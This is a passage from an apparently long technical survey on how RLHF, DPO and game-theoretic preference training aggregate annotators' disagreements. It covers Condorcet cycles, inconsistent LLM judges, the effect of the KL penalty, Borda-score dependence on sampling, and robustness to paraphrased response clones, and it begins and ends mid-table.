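| *BallotRank* | US elections | 538 | 99.6% |
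| *BallotRank* | Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 98.7% |
| *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation* | Ranked-choice elections | 1,171 | 98.9% |
| *BallotRank* | Polls on a free voting website | 22,309 | 73.6% |

Political elections in which no candidate beats all the others are rare enough for researchers to study individually. *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023) documents one and reports only one earlier case among hundreds of ranked-choice elections, a 2021 city council race in Minneapolis.

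The website polls vary widely in the numbers of voters and options, and small groups are more likely to produce ties and accidental cycles. Ties matter a lot in some data. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) examined a mixed collection that includes sports results and rankings of cities. In that collection, 86% of elections had a Condorcet winner, and another 8% had an option that no rival beat but at least one tied. Among the city rankings, only 37% had a Condorcet winner, and another 28% had an option that was unbeaten but tied with at least one rival.

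Sets of language model responses probably lack a Condorcet winner more often than political elections do. Elections have few candidates and thousands of voters, and parties give voters a shared way to order the candidates. A small poll with many options is closer to a panel of annotators judging responses, though everyone voting in a poll sees the same list, which may not be true of annotators.

### Inconsistent model judges

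Many developers use a language model instead of people to judge responses, and most measurements of cycles in these comparisons come from such models. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had two OpenAI models compare answers to the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval, a benchmark for following instructions. They chose four sets of three language models and counted how often the judge's preferences among the three answers to an instruction were inconsistent. The rate was 4% to 8% for GPT-4-Turbo and 21% to 23% for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

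A judge that tossed a coin for every comparison would produce a cycle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible outcomes for three pairs are cycles. GPT-3.5-Turbo did not do much better. GPT-4-Turbo was least consistent when the three language models were of similar quality, as one would expect if it judged near ties less reliably. The order of the answers also influenced both judges, but it did not explain all the inconsistency.

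*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found a lower rate: GPT-4o's labels on the Nectar dataset were inconsistent for 2% of sets of three responses. The rate depended on the method as well as the judge. Asking judges to reason step by step when comparing pairs made them more accurate but less consistent.

These figures all count cycles in which one judge contradicts itself, so none of them measures how often people's opinions form a Condorcet cycle. To tell the two kinds of cycle apart, a researcher can first check whether each judge's own comparisons are consistent.

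A judge can be consistent within one set of comparisons and still be unreliable. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) point out that a judge who invents a new random ranking for each run never produces a cycle within a run. They therefore measured both cycles within a run and agreement between runs for three language models that prioritised homeless households for housing and emergency patients for treatment. LLaMA had the fewest cycles, but Qwen's rankings were the most stable between runs.

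Some developers remove cycles before training because they assume the cycles are errors. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) proposes one such method and acknowledges that it fails if the cycles are real, for example because one response is more accurate and another more creative. *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024) reports that removing cycles improved results on several benchmarks, and infers that most of the cycles were noise. This is plausible for model judges, but the improvement is weak evidence, because a method can score higher on a benchmark with one standard of quality by discarding real disagreement.

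*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) tests its method on datasets of 216 to 363 cyclic examples, which it built by switching between criteria such as honesty and helpfulness from one pair to the next. The results therefore show that a method can represent cycles, but not how common cycles are. A poor fit to a scoring model doesn't prove that there is a cycle either. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) explains that preferences can have a cyclic component too weak to reverse any majority. In the five-annotator example, no set of scores fits the shares, but A still beats both rivals.

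### Human votes and the mix of users

The largest sets of human comparisons come from Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) analysed 33,000 of its conversations, covering 20 language models. The paper's rankings mostly agreed with the site's, but applying maximal lotteries repeatedly revealed a cycle among three of the lower-ranked models.

*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* used a more recent set of 37,109 votes on 23 models and split them by the language of the prompt: 26,172 in English, 4,842 in Polish, 3,530 in Russian and 2,565 in Chinese. For the pooled votes, the maximal lottery gave all the probability to Gemini 2.5 Pro. A lottery designed to do as well as possible in the language group where it does worst divided the probability among four models.

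The figures in the paper's example of two pooled groups, mentioned earlier, show how much the mix of users can matter. In an English-speaking group, 80% prefer model 1 to model 2, model 2 to model 3, and model 1 to model 3. A Spanish-speaking group has the same preferences except that 80% prefer model 3 to model 1, which creates a cycle. If the English-speaking group makes up a share α of the votes, the pooled margin of model 3 over model 1 is 0.6(1 − 2α), and the other two margins stay at 0.6. The formula for cycles of three then gives these lotteries:

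| English-speaking share | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 40% | 45% | 9% | 45% |
| 49% | 49.5% | 1% | 49.5% |
| 51% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

No majority changes direction between the first and third rows, but model 2's probability falls almost to zero. Between the third and fourth rows, a difference of two users in a hundred determines whether model 3 gets half the probability or none. The same would be true of responses, so a developer who recruits slightly more annotators from one group could remove another group's preferred answer without anybody changing their mind.

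There are too few real votes to show how often this happens. The 23 models form 253 pairs, with an average of about 147 votes each overall and only ten in Chinese. The paper reports that language groups often prefer different models, but its most extreme example, Gemini 2.0 Flash against Opus 4, rests on 54 votes in English, 17 in Polish, ten in Russian and five in Chinese. Some of these differences are probably sampling error. The standard maximal lottery's win rate was also about six percentage points lower on new votes than on the votes used to calculate it, which suggests that it partly fitted noise.

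These votes also compare models across many prompts, and averaging can hide cycles that exist for individual prompts. Xu and colleagues found no cycles among 20 models after averaging GPT-4-Turbo's judgements over all the instructions, even though it was inconsistent on individual ones. Averaging can also create cycles, because models with different strengths can beat one another in a circle even if every prompt has a clear best answer.

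None of these studies measures how often people's comparisons of several responses to the same prompt have no Condorcet winner. Whether there is a winner determines whether the game's equilibrium mixes responses. Measuring this would take many annotators per prompt. With ten, a response that 60% of the population prefers to a rival fails to get a majority 37% of the time. With 101, the chance is still about 2% for each such pair.

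## What the KL penalty does to each method

The outcomes described so far are mostly for training without the KL penalty, which keeps the model close to the reference model. Developers nearly always include the penalty, and both methods then leave some probability on every response the reference model can produce. How much probability a minority-preferred response keeps depends on the penalty's weight, τ, and on how often the reference model gave that response.

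### The two solutions

With the penalty, reward-model training maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − τ Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

where π_ref is the reference model's distribution. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the solution. A small increase in π(y) changes this objective at the rate r(y) − τ(log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1). At the maximum, the rate must be the same for every response, because otherwise moving probability from one response to another would help. So log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) equals r(y)/τ plus a constant, which gives

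π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/τ).

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and the constant makes the probabilities add up to 1.

In the game, both players pay the penalty. Munos and colleagues define the payoff to π as P(π ≻ π′) − τ KL(π, π_ref) + τ KL(π′, π_ref). Against a fixed opponent π′, the win rate P(y ≻ π′) takes the place of the reward, and the same derivation applies. At equilibrium the opponent is a copy of the policy, so, as Zhou and colleagues show, the solution satisfies

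π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ).

Here π appears on both sides, so one normally has to solve for it numerically. Munos and colleagues prove that exactly one policy satisfies the condition. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies this policy as a quantal response equilibrium, a concept from the 1990s for players who are more likely to choose better options but don't always choose the best one.

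Both formulas multiply the reference probability by a positive number, so if the reference model gives every response a nonzero probability, the trained policy does too. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states this result as a theorem for penalised games. With the penalty, both methods also return the reference model unchanged when annotators split evenly on every pair, because the multiplier is then the same for every response.

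### The same τ on two different scales

Suppose the reference model gives each of two responses half the time. If a share p of annotators prefers the first, its reward exceeds the second's by log(p/(1 − p)), and reward-model training makes the first response (p/(1 − p))^(1/τ) times as likely as the second. In the game, the first response's win rate exceeds the second's by p − ½ whatever the opponent does, so the first becomes exp((p − ½)/τ) times as likely as the second. The table gives the probability of the majority response.

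| Annotators' split | Reward-model training, τ = 1 | Reward-model training, τ = 0.1 | Game, τ = 1 | Game, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51/49 | 51% | 60% | 50% | 52% |
| 60/40 | 60% | 98% | 52% | 73% |
| 80/20 | 80% | 99.9999% | 57% | 95% |
| 99/1 | 99% | almost 100% | 62% | 99% |

Comparing the two methods at the same τ is unfair because reward-model training uses log-odds and the game uses win rates. The difference in scale makes the game appear to change the policy much less. For a 60/40 split, the log-odds are 0.405 and the difference in win rates is 0.1, so the game with τ = 0.1 gives the same policy as reward-model training with τ ≈ 0.4. No fixed conversion works for every split, since the ratio of the log-odds to the difference in win rates is about 4 for narrow majorities, 5.5 for a 90/10 split and 9.4 for a 99/1 split.

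*Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* shows that the scale is the only difference when the Bradley–Terry model holds. If the game's payoff is the log-odds of each preference share, the payoff for y against z is r(y) − r(z). The opponent's choice then has no effect on which response is best, and the game reduces to reward-model training.

With the ordinary payoff, the penalty can lead the two methods to favour different policies, even when the Bradley–Terry model holds and both would have the same target without the penalty. Munos and colleagues give an example with scores of 0 for y1, log 9 for y2 and log 2 for y3. Suppose the penalty is strong enough to keep y1 twice as likely as y2, so that training can only choose between y3 and a mixture of y1 and y2 in that ratio. The mixture has the higher average score, 0.73 against 0.69, so maximising the score favours it. But annotators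 prefer y3 to a response drawn from the mixture 50.5% of the time, so the game favours y3.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers usually set the KL penalty's weight between 0.01 and 0.1 for RLHF and DPO. At 0.1, a response that 20% of annotators prefer appears about once in a million answers. The response still has a nonzero probability, but almost no user would ever see it.

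The penalty softens the jump that both methods make when the majority switches from one response to the other. As the share who prefer a response rises from 49% to 51%, reward-model training with τ = 0.1 raises that response's probability from 40% to 60%. With τ = 0.01, it rises from 2% to 98%, so the policy is still nearly all-or-nothing. In the game with τ = 0.01, the probability rises from 27% to 73%.

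### The five annotators with a penalty

In the five-annotator example, the reward model's fitted scores were about 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C. If the reference model produces each response a third of the time, the penalised policies are as follows.

| τ | Reward-model training: A, B, C | Game: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38%, 51%, 11% | 36%, 37%, 27% |
| 0.43 | 32%, 66%, 2% | 40%, 40%, 20% |
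| 0.2 | 18%, 82%, 0.04% | 49%, 40%, 11% |
| 0.1 | 5%, 95%, 0.00002% | 64%, 31%, 5% |
| 0.05 | 0.2%, 99.8%, almost 0% | 83%, 15%, 3% |

Reward-model training puts B first at every τ, and a weaker penalty increases its lead. In the game, the order depends on τ, and at τ = 1 B is slightly more likely than A, even though A is the Condorcet winner.

The reason is that a strong penalty also holds the opponent close to the reference model. P(y ≻ π) is then close to P(y ≻ π_ref), which is the response's Borda score when the reference model supplies the rivals. Counting a comparison with itself as a tie, these scores are 0.57 for A, 0.63 for B and 0.30 for C. When τ is large, each response's probability is approximately

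π_ref(y) · (1 + (P(y ≻ π_ref) − ½)/τ),

so the game raises responses in the order of their Borda scores.

As τ falls, the opponent moves away from the reference and gives C less often. This shrinks B's advantage over A, which comes from B's unanimous wins over C. A's win rate against the policy exceeds B's by 0.1 − 0.5π(C), so A overtakes B once C's probability falls below 20%. With a uniform reference, this happens at τ = 0.3/log 2, or about 0.43. A developer who uses the game to get the Condorcet winner may therefore get Borda's order instead if the penalty is too strong.

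The same shift happens in cycles. In the earlier cycle of twenty annotators, the unpenalised game produced y1, y2 and y3 with probabilities 14%, 57% and 29%. With a uniform reference and τ = 0.1, the probabilities are about 21%, 35% and 44%, which follow the Borda order. Response y2 is more likely than y3 only when τ is below about 0.046. A moderate penalty can therefore hide some of the stranger behaviour of maximal lotteries.

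By contrast, Halpern and colleagues point out that reward-model training raises or lowers responses relative to the reference model in the order of their Borda scores, whatever the weight of the KL penalty. If the reference model generated the responses that annotators compared, the game with a strong KL penalty uses the same scores on a different scale.

### Training against the reference model itself

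A developer can also make the reference model the opponent throughout training. The solution is then

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π_ref)/τ),

which uses Borda scores against the reference model at every τ. In the five-annotator example with τ = 0.1, this gives A 33%, B 65% and C 2%. The ordinary game gives A 64% and B 31% with the same penalty and the same preference matrix, so the choice of opponent alone reverses the result.

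Munos and colleagues trained summarisation policies against a blend of the current policy and the reference model, varying the reference model's weight from 0 to 1. PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, judged the summaries. It preferred those from pure self-play (weight 0) to those from training against the reference model alone (weight 1) 79% of the time. Weights of 0.125 to 0.375 did best overall.

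This is weak evidence for one voting rule over another. The self-play policy also beat the reference model more often (98% of the time, compared with 94% for the other policy), even though the other policy was trained to do exactly that. Differences in how far each run moved from the reference model, or in how well it trained, probably explain part of the gap. Munos and colleagues did not tune the settings for each method and did not claim that the experiment proves any method is better.

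### Responses that are rare in the reference model

The game's formula limits how far annotators can change the model. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ) lies between 1 and exp(1/τ). Training can therefore change the odds between two responses by at most a factor of exp(1/τ), which is about 2.7 for τ = 1 and 22,000 for τ = 0.1. The limit also applies to the odds between groups of responses, such as religious and secular advice.

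Suppose the reference model gives religious advice in 1% of its answers about mourning and gives each of three secular answers 33% of the time. Annotators prefer the religious answer to each secular one by 60% to 40%, and their preferences among the secular answers form a symmetric cycle. With τ = 0.1, the game raises the share of religious advice to 2.7%. Reward-model training raises it to 37%, still less than half, even though a majority prefers the religious answer to each alternative. With τ = 1, the game raises the share to 1.1% and reward-model training raises it to 1.5%.

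Reward-model training has no general limit like the game's, because scores can grow without bound as preferences approach unanimity. But both methods multiply the reference probability, so a response that starts at zero stays at zero. *SAGE* (2026) makes the same point about training language models to solve problems with checkable answers. If the reference model rarely uses a valid line of reasoning, a reward increases the probability of that reasoning only in proportion to its low starting value.

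For open-ended text, almost every individual response is rare. A particular hundred-word answer might have a reference probability of 10⁻⁴⁰. With τ = 0.1, the game can raise this to at most about 2 × 10⁻³⁶, even if the answer wins a majority against every other answer. For that answer to get most of the probability, τ would have to be at most about 0.011, near the bottom of the usual range. At ordinary values of τ, the game therefore changes how often the model gives different kinds of answer, and many texts of each kind remain possible.

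The KL penalty can preserve variety only if the reference model's outputs are varied. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested several penalty weights on a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, using tasks with checkable answers. On the PantryPlan task, the untrained policy scored 0.91 on the paper's diversity measure, and a policy trained with a penalty weight of 0.3 scored 0.93. On MathIR, a mathematical task, a policy trained with the same weight scored 0.10 for diversity and found a correct answer within eight attempts on 21% of problems. A method that rehearsed correct solutions found during training reached 82%, though its diversity was lower, at 0.04.

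### Preference collapse

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) object mainly to the reference model's influence on the trained policy. They want the policy to match the reward model's preferences, which they define as π(y) = exp(r(y))/Σ exp(r(z)). With two responses, the policy would then give each one as often as annotators prefer it. Training the policy on the reward model with a KL penalty achieves this when τ = 1 and the reference model is uniform. But if annotators split 60/40 and the reference model gives the majority's response only 10% of the time, training with τ = 1 raises that to just 14%.

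Xiao and colleagues use "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the reference model gives one of two responses almost no probability and the trained model therefore ignores the people who prefer that response. Replacing the KL divergence with another f-divergence doesn't help, because the reference probability still multiplies the result. Liu and colleagues use the same term to warn about reward-model training without regularisation. The causes are opposite, since the reference model has too much influence in the first case and the penalty is too weak in the second.

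As evidence that collapse happens in practice, Xiao and colleagues generated two responses to each of many prompts and compared their probabilities under the reference model. One was usually far more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread. They suggest length as a possible reason. A text's probability is a product with one factor per token (a word or piece of a word), so longer texts are usually much less probable. This weakens the evidence, because there are many more long texts than short ones, and a short text can be a billion times as probable as a long one even when the view it expresses is no more common in the model's responses.

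### Replacing the penalty to match annotators' shares

Xiao and colleagues then asked which regulariser would give the matching policy exactly. Let R(π(y)) be an unknown bonus that depends only on the response's probability, and let the policy maximise the average of r(y) + R(π(y)). At the maximum,

r(y) + R(π(y)) + π(y) R′(π(y))

must be the same for every response. For the policy to match the reward model, r(y) must equal log π(y) plus a constant. Substituting this in gives a differential equation whose solution is

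R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π,

where the constants C₁ and C₂ do not affect the best policy. The average of −log π(y) is the policy's entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a distribution is. So the matching regulariser is an entropy bonus with a weight of exactly 1 and no reference model.

With two responses, this works for every split. The same bonus would not work in the game, because a 60/40 split would need a weight of about 0.25 and a 90/10 split would need about 0.18.

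With three or more responses, a policy can match the reward model and still differ from annotators' first choices. In the five-annotator example, the bonus gives A 38%, B 51% and C 11%, as does the penalty with τ = 1 and a uniform reference. The annotators' first choices split 60%, 40% and 0%. The method removes the reference model's influence but not the errors in the scores.

Training without a reference model also produced bad text. Perplexity measures how improbable each token of the output is under the model, and lower values usually mean more natural text. For OPT-1.3B, a small language model from Meta, perplexity was about 7 with the KL penalty and over 2,300 with the entropy bonus. The bonus rewards the model for spreading probability widely, and almost all possible strings of tokens are meaningless, so many meaningless strings get some probability.

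Xiao and colleagues therefore proposed a conditional version. Responses whose reference probability is above a threshold get the entropy bonus, and the rest get the ordinary KL penalty with a weight of 1. The solution is proportional to exp(r(y)) above the threshold and to π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)) below it. This restores readable text, but responses that are rare in the reference model stay rare.

They trained Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B on the HH-RLHF data with each method. They measured mismatch as the average KL divergence between the language model's relative probabilities for two responses and the reward model's preference between them, so zero is a perfect match. Before training, they divided the reward by β, which has the same effect on standard training as a penalty of weight β. The table uses the threshold with the lowest mismatch in each case.

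| Model and β | Mismatch, KL penalty | Mismatch, conditional | Perplexity, KL penalty | Perplexity, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, β = 1 | 2.23 | 1.57 | 4.8 | 5.6 |
| Llama-2-7B, β = 0.1 | 1.53 | 1.33 | 5.5 | 6.2 |
| OPT-1.3B, β = 1 | 1.17 | 0.89 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| OPT-1.3B, β = 0.1 | 1.16 | 0.68 | 6.8 | 7.1 |

Xiao and colleagues highlight improvements of 29% and 41%, in the first and last rows. But with β = 0.1, the target itself is lopsided, because dividing the reward by 0.1 turns a 60/40 preference into 98/2. With β = 1, the improvement for OPT-1.3B is 24%.

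The remaining mismatch is also large. If the reward model estimates that only 21% of people prefer one of two responses, a model that always gives that response has a mismatch of 1.57. In all four cases, the conditional method also had lower entropy than the standard one and produced answers nearly twice as long or longer, so a better match did not mean more varied output. The thresholds ranged from 0.1 to 0.5, far above the probability of any whole response of ordinary length. This suggests that the researchers applied the rule to individual tokens, although their theorem is about whole responses.

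### Splitting the penalty in two

Slocum and colleagues also blame the KL penalty for the loss of minority views, and they locate the problem in its two functions. The penalty rewards entropy, and it also rewards responses that the reference model considers probable, but both parts have the same weight. They give the entropy part a weight α and the reference part a weight β, which leads to

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) · exp(r(y)/α).

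With α = β, this is the ordinary penalised policy. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the reward has the same effect as in the matching policy, but the reference model has much less influence. If the reference model gives one response a thousand times less often than another, that response starts with a disadvantage of only a factor of two. This reduces the problem of rare responses without removing the reference model.

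*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising the average reward, not the KL penalty, drives the policy towards a single outcome, and that the penalty only resists this. The formulas partly support both sides. Without the penalty, the policy would lose minority responses entirely, so the penalty can't be the source of all the loss. But an uneven reference model also distorts the result at every penalty weight, even those high enough to preserve plenty of variety.

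Even with their split penalty, Slocum and colleagues got the best results from values of α between the ordinary penalty and full proportionality, because quality fell when α was large. They suggest label noise as one reason. If 40% of annotators chose a response by mistake, a model that gives it 40% of the time repeats their mistake, and favouring the majority corrects it. If they chose it because they want something different, favouring the majority suppresses their preference. A developer choosing α can't tell these cases apart from the labels alone.

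## How the choice of compared responses affects the result

A response's Borda score is an average over the responses it is compared with, so showing annotators a different mix of responses can change which response the reward model scores highest, even if no annotator's preferences change.

### The one-fifth threshold

In the five-annotator example, three annotators rank A, B, C and two rank B, C, A. Suppose a developer draws both responses in each comparison independently, and let d_A, d_B and d_C be the shares of A, B and C among the responses drawn. With identical responses counted as ties, the Borda scores are

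- A: 0.5d_A + 0.6d_B + 0.6d_C
- B: 0.4d_A + 0.5d_B + d_C

Since d_A + d_B = 1 − d_C, A's lead over B is

0.1(1 − d_C) − 0.4d_C = 0.1 − 0.5d_C.

The reward model therefore ranks A above B only if C makes up less than one fifth of the sample, however the rest is divided between A and B. The table assumes an even division.

| Share of C in the sample | Borda score of A | Borda score of B | Reward-model training produces |
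|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.55 | 0.45 | A |
| 10% | 0.56 | 0.51 | A |
| 20% | 0.56 | 0.56 | Either |
| 33% | 0.57 | 0.63 | B |
| 50% | 0.58 | 0.73 | B |

If a share q of annotators hold the first ranking and the rest hold the second, then by the same calculation A comes first only when q is above (1 + d_C)/2. Raising C's share of the sample by two percentage points therefore helps B as much as moving one per cent of the annotators from A's side to B's. When C makes up half the sample, A needs the support of more than 75% of annotators to come first.

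Without C, both training methods select A, which wins 60% to 40%. Adding C as a third of the sample reverses the reward model's result but not the game's, as in the Gemma test with an added colour. The game still selects A because A beats each rival and the game's payoff doesn't depend on how often annotators saw C.

Even if the comparisons with C are informative, the annotators' rankings don't determine whether those comparisons should count for 10% of the result or 50%.

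### The same dependence in DPO

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO, which skips the separate reward model, also raises and lowers the probabilities of responses, relative to the reference model, in the order of their Borda scores. In one of the paper's examples, half the users value three responses y1, y2 and y3 at 6, 1 and 4, and the other half value them at 3, 9 and 4. Each user chooses between two responses with Bradley–Terry probabilities based on their own values.

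Overall, y2 wins 50.2% of its comparisons with y1. Against y3, y1 wins 57.5% and y2 only 52.0%, so a larger share of comparisons with y3 helps y1. If the developer samples y1 and y2 equally often, raising y3's share of the sample from 2% to 4% switches DPO's preference from y2 to y1. The threshold is about 3.7%, much lower than one fifth, because y1 and y2 are almost tied in direct comparisons.

Shirali and colleagues stress that unlimited data wouldn't remove this dependence. More comparisons make the estimated Borda scores more accurate, but the scores still depend on the distribution that the developer sampled. The game's solution would be y2 for any distribution, because y2 beats both other responses.

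The same researchers looked for the effect in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They estimated how much Republicans, Democrats and others valued each answer, then calculated Borda scores. With all answers sampled equally, "not too likely" came first, although each group ranked it only second or third. When the researchers moved a fifth of the sampling probability between answers, a different answer came first. They call this change slight, although a fifth is a large share. Because they inferred the comparisons from the survey answers, the result shows that realistic opinions can produce the effect but not how often they do.

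### Paraphrases in the reward model's data

Language models often give the same answer in many wordings, which can unintentionally distort the sample. Suppose a developer samples evenly from A, C and four wordings of B, and that annotators are indifferent between the wordings. C is now only a sixth of the sample, so A overtakes B, whose wordings tie with one another while A beats them all. Adding a second wording of C to one wording each of A, B and C instead raises C's share from a third to a half and increases B's lead.

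Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, define a property that would rule this out. They represent each response as a point in space, so that similar responses are close together. A training method is robust to approximate clones if, for every set of responses and every tolerance δ > 0, there is a distance ε > 0 with the following property. Whenever a developer adds a response x′ within ε of an existing response x,

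- the fitted scores of x and x′ differ by at most δ, and
- no existing response's score changes by more than δ.

The definition assumes that the recorded preference shares match the population's before and after the addition, so sampling error can't cause a failure. Standard reward-model training still fails to meet the definition, because adding even an exact copy of a response changes every response's average win rate.

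Their remedy is to give each response y a weight w(y), equal to the fraction of the whole response space that lies closer to y than to any other candidate. Training then minimises

− Σ w(y) w(z) P(y ≻ z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)) + (λ/2) Σ w(y) r(y)²,

where λ sets the strength of the small penalty on large scores. In their illustration, the response space is a square with sides of length 1, and the developer adds a near-copy of the response at (1, 1).

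| Response's position | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1), the near-copy | – | 0.395 |

The two similar responses together have a weight of 0.42, close to the 0.375 that one of them had alone, so the others lose little. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted method is robust to approximate clones if annotators' values change smoothly with distance.

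They tested it on the prompt "Describe Paris", using GPT-4o-mini to write the descriptions and to simulate three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Standard training scored romance highest on the original data and art highest after they added near-copies. The weighted method's average scores barely changed. They chose this example to show the problem, and note that it doesn't indicate how common near-copies are in real data.

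Weighted training still ranks responses by a Borda score, but the weights replace the sampling frequencies. In the five-annotator example, A now comes first only if less than a fifth of the response space lies closest to C. That share depends on how the developer measures distance and where the space ends. Halpern and colleagues say that the developer no longer has to detect duplicates, but must instead specify when responses count as close. A strange response with no neighbours can get a large weight, and two sentences that differ only by the word "not" may be close in the chosen space even though annotators feel very differently about them.

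### Copies in the preference game

Voting theorists define a copy more strictly. In *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, Brandl and Brandt (2026) treat alternatives as clones if no voter ranks anything else between them. Under maximal lotteries, adding clones of an alternative leaves the probability of every other alternative unchanged. The clones share the original's probability in the proportions they would get in a contest among themselves.

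For example, suppose three responses form a cycle with equal margins and each has a probability of one third. If a developer adds a second wording of y1 that 60% of annotators prefer to the first, the new wording gets the whole third, the old one gets nothing, and the other two responses keep theirs. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* proves that adding variants that do no better than the original against any opponent also leaves the other probabilities unchanged.

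*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) shows that maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic rule that satisfies both the condition on how clones share their probability and a second condition on combining groups of voters. Under the second condition, if two groups would each choose a lottery, the combined group must choose it as well. Borda's rule satisfies this second condition but is sensitive to clones.

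A KL penalty changes the guarantee because it makes each response's probability also proportional to its reference probability. Adding a new wording of an answer then leaves the answer's total probability unchanged only if the reference model splits the answer's existing probability between the wordings.

Approximate copies can change the lottery even without a penalty. Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, gives a family of examples, the second smallest of which has five voters:

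- two rank a, b, c
- two rank c, b, a
- one ranks a, c, b

Four of the five rank a and b next to each other, so suppose these are two wordings of one answer. If the developer offers only b and c, c wins by three to two and gets all the probability. If the developer adds a, then a beats both b and c by three to two and gets all the probability, so the model goes from never giving the answer to always giving it. Reward-model training with even sampling also switches from favoring c to favoring a, since the Borda scores are 0.6 for a, 0.5 for c and 0.4 for b.

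The result can reverse however closely the copy resembles the original. For example, it still reverses with 500 voters in each of the first two groups and one in the third, where a single voter out of 1,001 separates a from b.

But the reversal needs a near tie. For a to beat c when b doesn't, enough annotators must rank a above c and c above b to make up b's deficit. If c beats b by 60% to 40%, more than 10% of all annotators must rank them this way. In the example with 1,001 voters, c beats b by a single vote. In Scottish elections, mini-jury votes and figure-skating results, Delemazure also found that removing one of two similar candidates changed the winner less often the closer the two were to being perfect clones. Those tests used other voting rules, but one would expect the same pattern here.

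### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

Maura-Rivero and colleagues say that maximal lotteries are independent of irrelevant alternatives. Whether this is true depends on the definition.

The most demanding requirement is that the choice between A and B depend only on how annotators rank those two. The game violates this. If A and B are the only responses and A beats B, A gets all the probability. Adding a response C that beats A and loses to B, with all three margins equal, reduces A to one third and raises B from zero to one third. The Gemma test couldn't detect this failure, because its favourite colour had an outright majority.

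A maximal lottery remains a solution when a new response wins no more than half of its comparisons against it, or when a response with zero probability is removed. If the solution is unique, adding such a new response doesn't change the lottery. Brandl and Brandt note that the solution is always unique for an odd number of voters with strict rankings. In the five-annotator example, the current lottery always gives A, and C loses to it by 60% to 40%, so the lottery remains a solution when C is added. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* lists this kind of stability as agenda consistency.

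Another version is closer to Kenneth Arrow's original condition, which concerns how a group ranks options. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017) applies that condition to lotteries, assuming that each person prefers whichever lottery is more likely to give them the response they rank higher. The group then prefers π to π′ if P(π ≻ π′) is above one half. This probability depends only on the responses that π and π′ can produce, so adding another response doesn't affect the comparison. It can still change which lottery is unbeaten, because it adds new lotteries to compare against.

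A fourth definition, from the psychologist Duncan Luce, requires the ratio between two options' probabilities to stay the same when a third is added. Reward-model training with a KL penalty satisfies this definition if the scores are fixed, but this is a disadvantage when one option is a copy of another. Maura-Rivero and colleagues use an example from a 2023 paper, *RLHF and IIA*, in which "feline" is added to the options "dog" and "cat". If all three have the same score and the same reference probability, the share of answers naming a cat rises from a half to two thirds. A maximal lottery violates Luce's condition but prevents this increase.

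### What the game needs from the data

The game's result depends on accurate estimates for the pairs that matter, but not on how often annotators see each pair. To establish that A is the Condorcet winner in the five-annotator example, a developer needs to know only that A beats both B and C. The comparison between B and C doesn't change the game's result, but it can change which response the reward model ranks first. With even sampling, the reward model would choose A if B's share against C were 70% instead of 100%.

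Choosing which pairs to compare is difficult because nobody knows the winner in advance. A hundred candidate responses form 4,950 pairs, of which only 99 involve any one response. Sampling responses from the current policy helps little if that policy rarely produces the eventual winner. Suppose it produces response B 99.9% of the time and response A the rest. Of 10,000 randomly sampled pairs, only about 20 will compare A with B. Even if 60% of annotators prefer A, A will fail to win a majority of those comparisons about a quarter of the time.

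When a pair of responses has no comparisons, the developer has to choose what result to assume. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* treats the pair as tied. If a developer does this for A and B in the five-annotator example, every mixture of the two becomes a solution, and the data no longer determine which mixture training reaches. Reward-model training without the A–B comparisons would rank B first, because B beats C unanimously and A beats C by only 60% to 40%. In the Gemma experiment, Maura-Rivero and colleagues assumed that any response in the dataset beats any response missing from it. This is sensible when the only valid answers are three colours, but in open-ended text it would prevent an answer that no annotator had seen from winning.

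### When the preference model is wrong about a near-even pair

Suppose that 51% of annotators prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C and 60% prefer C to B. A is the Condorcet winner and should get all the probability. But suppose the learned preference model puts A's share against B at 49%. The three responses now appear to form a cycle, and the formula for cycles of three gives these results:

| Response | Correct probability | Probability with the error |
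|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 48% |
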